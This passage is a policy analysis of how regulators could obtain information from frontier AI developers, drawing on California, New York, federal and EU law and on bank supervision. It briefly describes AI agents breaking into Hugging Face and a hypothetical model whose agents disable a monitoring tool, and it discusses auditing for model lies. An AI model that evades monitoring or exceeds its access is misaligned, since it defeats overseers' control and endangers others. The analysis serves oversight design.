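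The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. That is a small sum for such a company, and the risk to its reputation may matter more, especially since journalists and competitors can compare the promises in its published framework with what it does.

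The public will see little of the incident reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, although the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Someone like MuckRock's Beryl Lipton therefore could not obtain the original reports. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information.

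Employees may fill some of the gaps. California's *SB 53* (2025) protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other employees have to rely on California's older whistleblower laws. The EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool.

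### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that she had signed it and said it would build on California's framework. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include making false statements.

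The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to assess the large developers and publish annual reports. California has no equivalent. Because the department already supervises companies that are reluctant to disclose information, its officials may be better prepared for the job than the staff of an emergency agency. The new office could still be delayed, as New York City's Office of Algorithmic Accountability was when it missed its deadline to open.

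The 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it starts only when the developer decides that an incident has happened. If a company investigates slowly or does not notice the problem, the limit does not start until it makes that decision.

President Trump has tried to override state laws like these. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed the Federal Communications Commission's chairman to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order could not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Congress may have become less willing to help, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Concerns about AI and data centres contributed to their win, according to voter surveys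 described in Uuk's newsletter.

### Federal powers in the United States

The federal government had a reporting rule for about 15 months. Biden's October 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. The order required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Wilfully refusing to provide information under that Act is a crime.

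In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had supplied the legal authority, but only the order applied it to AI, so the reporting duty ended with the order.

Federal testing of AI models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The centre may learn a great deal through these agreements, but it cannot force a company to give it access to a model.

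The federal government can sometimes stop a model even when it has no general right to inspect one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national-security grounds, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Such an order gives the company a strong reason, but not necessarily a duty, to explain itself.

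The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has a general power to order companies to provide information, and has already used it on frontier developers. In January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to report on their AI investments and partnerships within 45 days. The orders covered commercial deals, not model safety.

The FTC can demand information from AI companies without a new AI law, because its founding statute lets it order companies to file reports for a study even if it suspects no violation. It can also investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be deceiving its customers. Each demand sets its own deadline, and the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. But the agency has to connect its questions to consumer protection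 or competition, and it usually keeps what it collects confidential. It also chooses its own cases, so it does not provide information regularly, and its next commissioners could lose interest in the subject.

### The six steps under current law

The table applies the six steps from agency to overseer to the developers, with the FTC as the example of a general federal power.

| Step | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | FTC |
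|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to ask | Commission can demand documents and access to models | None in SB 53; attorney general has general subpoena power | Developers must publish protocols and report incidents to the state | Subpoenas, and orders to file reports |
| What counts | Anything needed to judge compliance; lawyers dispute whether this includes testing | Catastrophic risks and a narrow list of incidents | Safety protocols and incidents | Business practices that affect consumers or competition |
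| Developer knows | Must track serious incidents | 15 days, starting at discovery | 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred | Depends on the company's records |
| Exemptions | Secrecy limits what the Commission passes on, not what it can demand | Redactions allowed with reasons; incident reports closed to records requests | Developers may redact published documents | Material usually stays confidential |
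| Who checks | AI Office, with outside experts if it chooses | Nobody routinely | New office in the Department of Financial Services | FTC staff, case by case |
| Consequence | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Court order to comply |

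## Which information powers the failures point to

An overseer of private AI developers probably needs legal powers to obtain information. Mayors and presidents often failed to get information from agencies whose heads they could dismiss, and they can't dismiss the head of a private company. This suggests that orders and goodwill would work even less well on developers, although agencies and companies differ in ways that weaken the argument.

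### Agencies and developers compared

Most of the missing federal inventories seem to result from neglect, since several agencies published something within months of outsiders pointing out that they were missing. A developer with a valuable model has stronger reasons to withhold information, because competitors could use what it discloses, plaintiffs could cite it in court, and a regulator could delay a profitable release. So although the public-sector record is good evidence that unenforced requests fail, it is poor evidence of how a determined company would respond to an enforced one.

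In other ways, companies are easier to oversee than agencies. Few companies have trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a regulator could contact all of them in a week, while the Stanford researchers struggled even to list the agencies they were checking. A government can also fine a company. A company can hardly forget that it has trained a frontier model, whereas someone at Homeland Security apparently forgot the airport cameras. But the company may well lose track of how its staff use the model afterwards.

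Developers have also volunteered far more than New York's agencies did. On 7 April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities (Notice & Comment, *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*). Federal officials knew about the model because Anthropic had chosen to work with them. OpenAI has backed a measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

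In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. New York's task force never had comparable access. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any company could leave without anyone announcing it, and could redact its own non-public information. METR also wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

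The companies have more control after something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The investigation is the closest parallel to New York because the organisation being investigated set the limits.

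The comparison therefore supports giving overseers a legal right to answers. It supports some of the more specific powers much less well.

### A right to request and inspect

The evidence is strongest for a right to obtain agencies' records. GAO has that right and could test the federal inventories, while New York's task force could only ask for information. Other differences between the two governments may explain part of the contrast, but Britain's voluntary register, which stayed nearly empty for three years, supports the same conclusion.

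A right to documents is of little use if the only documents are summaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of developers, lists what auditors would need besides the model: accounts of computing power, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. New York's dissenters wanted the same kind of material on a smaller scale.

The examiners should also have the right to demand information themselves. In New York, if only the mayor's officials had been able to issue subpoenas, they might never have done so.

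### A definition that covers internal use

California's agencies reported no high-risk systems in one year and six the next under the same statute, so whoever interprets a definition can read it so narrowly that nothing qualifies. A developer could similarly treat a model as research while its staff rely on it every day.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found this risk in every framework they studied. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, but their duties depend on terms such as "extensively", which neither law defines. The EU requires a detailed report on a model when a company puts it on the market, but for an internal model the main document is the company's general safety framework. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give regulators access to code and model weights, but they could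 enforce that access only after a company released the model. Still, the law has moved quickly. In April 2025, the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* described the governance of internal use as apparently absent.

The case for letting the overseer update the definition is mostly inference from New York's task force, which spent more than a year stuck with a definition it couldn't change. The nearest precedent is OMB, which regularly rewrites its instructions to agencies. It used that freedom to deal sensibly with office software, but in 2025 it also gave agencies more room to take uses off the high-impact list.

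A more recent federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows the same danger. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so the official could release companies from the law but could not bring one in if cheaper training methods made a smaller model dangerous. The bill is not law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

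### Records and signed nil returns

The evidence for nil returns (statements that there is nothing to report) is good, because the Stanford researchers could test the housing department's statement but not other agencies' silence. California's column of "no" shows that the form of the statement also matters. For developers, a useful return would be a quarterly statement, signed by a named officer, that the company has trained and used no covered models beyond those listed and has had no reportable incidents beyond those reported. It would give a reason for each borderline exclusion. SB 53 does not require such a statement.

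A duty to keep records has less direct support. Public-records requests in New York sometimes failed because the agency said it had no record, but nobody has tested whether a duty to create records would have changed that. An incident at Anthropic makes the need for one plausible. In August 2026 the company disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on some 133 million contractor chats over about eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An overseer could investigate such a gap afterwards only if the company had kept the chats, or at least a log of them.

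### Secure handling instead of exemptions

Local Law 49's exemptions let agencies decline to show task force members anything proprietary or sensitive. An overseer can instead have the right to see such material under conditions that protect it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests clean rooms (controlled spaces for examining sensitive material), tiered access, and monitored, time-limited sessions. Auditors without technical access should say that they can offer only limited assurance.

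Anthropic has already shared confidential information with an outside reviewer by agreement. For its review of the company's Sabotage Risk Report, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages redacted from the public one, and Anthropic responded to more than two dozen questions. This is evidence that a developer can share secrets with an outsider it trusts, but nobody has shown that the same arrangement works with a regulator it doesn't trust.

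### Checks that do not depend on the company

GAO's tests could not reveal uses that agencies had left out, such as the airport cameras. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem for AI regulators, who need information to know where to look but can get it only by looking. So the overseer needs some sources of information that the company does not control.

An oversight body can test the models itself. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, using a small neural network as the auditor. They varied how much the auditor could see inside the model, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as their measure of computing power.

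- To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access to the model's internals.
- To detect a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by large language models, the first step inside the model gave most of the benefit. With kinds of lie the auditor had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help.

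An overseer can therefore estimate a model's error rate by querying it enough times, but needs to examine its internals if it suspects cheating. The first two experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models.

Cloud providers are another possible source, since they have records of the companies that rent their computers for very large training runs. An overseer could compare those records with a developer's list of models. This is an inference from the airport case, and the comparison would not work for developers that own their data centres.

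Employees may know about a model that appears in no outside record. The internal documents The Markup obtained about New York's child-protection model were far more informative than the agency's own entry. SB 53 protects some employees who act as whistleblowers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act.

### Penalties for silence and falsehood

The evidence for penalties is mostly about incentives. Reporting a high-impact use creates extra work for a federal agency, and omissions usually go unnoticed.

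A developer faces the same choice with more money at stake. If it thinks the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering an omission, a maximum fine of $1 million costs it $100,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a major release. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so six months of concealment could cost about $180 million if discovered, or $18 million on average. The odds are invented, but the example shows why a fine should grow with time and why it should be larger for hiding an incident than for having one. A daily penalty would also have been useful against delays like that of a New York office that extended one records request 17 times.

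### An unreleased model, step by step

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff "heavily" used "Model 2", a model it did not plan to release, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates internally. Staff had been able to use its earlier Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

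A hypothetical developer that chooses to publish nothing finishes a model in January and lets staff use it to write code and run experiments, with fewer safeguards than a public product would have. In March, some of the model's agents disable a monitoring tool to finish a task. Staff notice in April, repair the tool and decide that nobody was in danger.

With only self-reporting rules like California's, the state would learn very little. The company would not have to write a transparency report, because it has released nothing. It would send a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summary might not name this model. It would report the March episode only if its lawyers decided that the model had deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. By June the state might know only that the company uses AI internally and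 considers the risk low.

The table adds the powers one at a time. Each row assumes that the overseer also has the powers above it.

| Power added | What the overseer could learn | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Right to request and inspect | Answers to any question it thinks of asking | The model, if the company calls it an experiment |
| Definition covering internal use | That the model exists, when staff began using it and for what | The March episode |
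| Records and signed nil returns | That logs of the episode exist, or that an officer has signed that there were no incidents | Anything the company redacts |
| Secure access to secrets | The logs and the company's test results | Flaws in the tests, and anything missing from the files |
| Independent checks | How the model behaves in the overseer's own tests, and any other model that a cloud provider or employee reveals | Whatever nobody outside management has noticed |
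| Penalties | Few new facts, but more reliable answers to everything above | Problems the company has not found |

The definition matters more than its place in the table might suggest, because the overseer cannot ask for the logs of a model it doesn't know exists. Timing also matters. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In this example, the report would arrive in January, before the agents disabled anything, instead of with the quarterly paperwork.

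Overseers cannot use information powers to obtain knowledge that the company itself lacks. Anthropic wrote in its own report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer measured increases in its models' capabilities. An overseer with every power in the table would have received the same uncertain answer, unless its own evaluators had better tests.

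### Secrets, speech and searches

Developers' fear of leaks is reasonable. Goyal and colleagues point out that even outsiders with ordinary query access can extract training data or train a rival model on the answers. A regulator that collected secrets from every developer would be an obvious target for hackers. But the overseer doesn't need to collect most of them. Its staff can read sensitive files and run tests on the developer's premises, under threat of prosecution for leaks, and take away only their conclusions. If a company strongly resists opening a model's internals, Goyal and colleagues suggest that the overseer can sometimes accept more queries and computing power instead. This doesn't work if the overseer needs to find out whether the company is cheating.

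American companies can also argue that disclosure laws force them to speak. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by exposing trade secrets and the First by compelling speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law and held that it probably does not violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*). But he warned that xAI might still win, and he applied a stricter test than courts traditionally use for disclosure rules, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

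The case is now before an appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that a broad ruling for the company could threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law.

A duty to report confidentially to a regulator is probably safer from legal challenge than a duty to publish, since the company is not addressing the public and businesses file such reports all the time. An overseer might therefore keep its own access even if a court struck down the duty to publish. Losing publication would still matter, because outsiders with no official role found many of the gaps in the government inventories.

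Surprise inspections face a different obstacle. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let police inspect hotel registers without notice and punished refusal with up to six months in jail. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains that an owner must first have the chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The rule is looser for "closely regulated" industries, but the court held that hotels are not one of them.

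AI development has been regulated for only a few years, so it might not count as a closely regulated industry either. Courts have doubted that a legislature can make an industry closely regulated just by ordering inspections of it. The question is unsettled even for older trades. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that requires some businesses to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the trade was closely regulated.

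The overseer of a developer can avoid most of this by making a written demand that the company may contest before a judge, with fines only if the company loses and still doesn't comply. This is slower, but a duty to preserve records would stop evidence from disappearing in the meantime. When a model is doing damage and speed matters most, the overseer could ask a judge for an urgent warrant.

### Small firms and unread paperwork

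Small firms rarely train frontier models, so the cost to them is easy to exaggerate. The FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier, only to companies with gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A smaller company with nothing to report can file a return saying so at almost no cost. The drawback of the tiers is that a smaller firm with a dangerous model would face lighter checks, which is a reason to let the overseer move a particular company up a tier.

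The complaint that reporting produces paperwork but not understanding is harder to answer, and federal inventories gave it plenty of support. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR could reach that judgement because it had unpublished material and people who knew how to read it, and most readers have neither. When Anthropic published its August report, most of the press led with the misalignment rating, and The Next Web thought that coverage had missed the more serious disclosure about the biological-weapons filters.

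Shorter reports with fixed fields would help, as they did with the federal inventories. But an overseer also needs the power to look beyond what companies report, or companies will learn to make their reports look good.

### Bank examiners as a model

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train a model above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at every level and, if necessary, delay a release. They could also find out about models that a company uses only internally. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had already suggested stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. Banking has the longest experience with this kind of supervision, and large American banks already have dedicated teams of supervisors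 who monitor them continuously.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how little this can achieve. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, studied the internal documents that the Federal Reserve released afterwards. The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years. Of its deposits, 94% were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

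Its supervisors had access to all of this. They concentrated much more on the bank's process for managing the risk of running short of cash than on how short it might be. In July 2022 the bank failed to hold the cash buffer that its own stress test required. The supervisors appear to have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was "operational" and took no action.

All six steps from the overseen body to the overseer had worked, but the overseers still did not understand the information or act on it. AI supervisors could easily make the same mistake, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both centre on a developer's written framework for managing risk. An official can check that a company follows its framework without learning what its models can do.

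In the nineteenth century, the federal bank regulator's main sanction against a bank that broke the rules was to close it, which was so drastic that the regulator often did nothing. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. An AI regulator that could only order a company to withdraw a model would have the same problem, which is another argument for daily fines.

Secrecy in bank supervision protects the banks, but it also hides how well the supervisors perform. Tahyar (2025), a lawyer who testified to a House subcommittee, said that many people responsible for overseeing bank supervision had never seen the supervisors' materials or attended a meeting with the supervisors. Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate and report on each bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, and outsiders often see the supervisors' work only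 through those reports. An AI law could require a similar public report after every serious incident. After the Hugging Face breach, two commentators quoted by Common Dreams called for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence when it investigates plane crashes.

Supervisors can also become too close to the companies they watch, especially when those companies could hire them at several times their salary. Private evaluators face the same risk. METR admitted that its working relationships had affected its judgement, and under the FRONTIER Act each of the largest developers would retain its own verifier. The bill would have GAO report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. Having the government assign and rotate verifiers would be a stronger protection, though this is untested for AI and there may be too few qualified people.

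That shortage of people is the most serious objection to giving overseers more powers. The EU's AI Office had few safety staff when its powers took effect, and the Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff by 30%. Tarullo thinks AI may be the best remedy for banking's supervisory failures. It could help officials read thousands of pages of logs, but a regulator using a developer's own model to review that developer would need another way to check the answers. In the meantime, an understaffed office would learn more by thoroughly examining two or three internal models each year than by collecting quarterly reports on every model without the time to read them.
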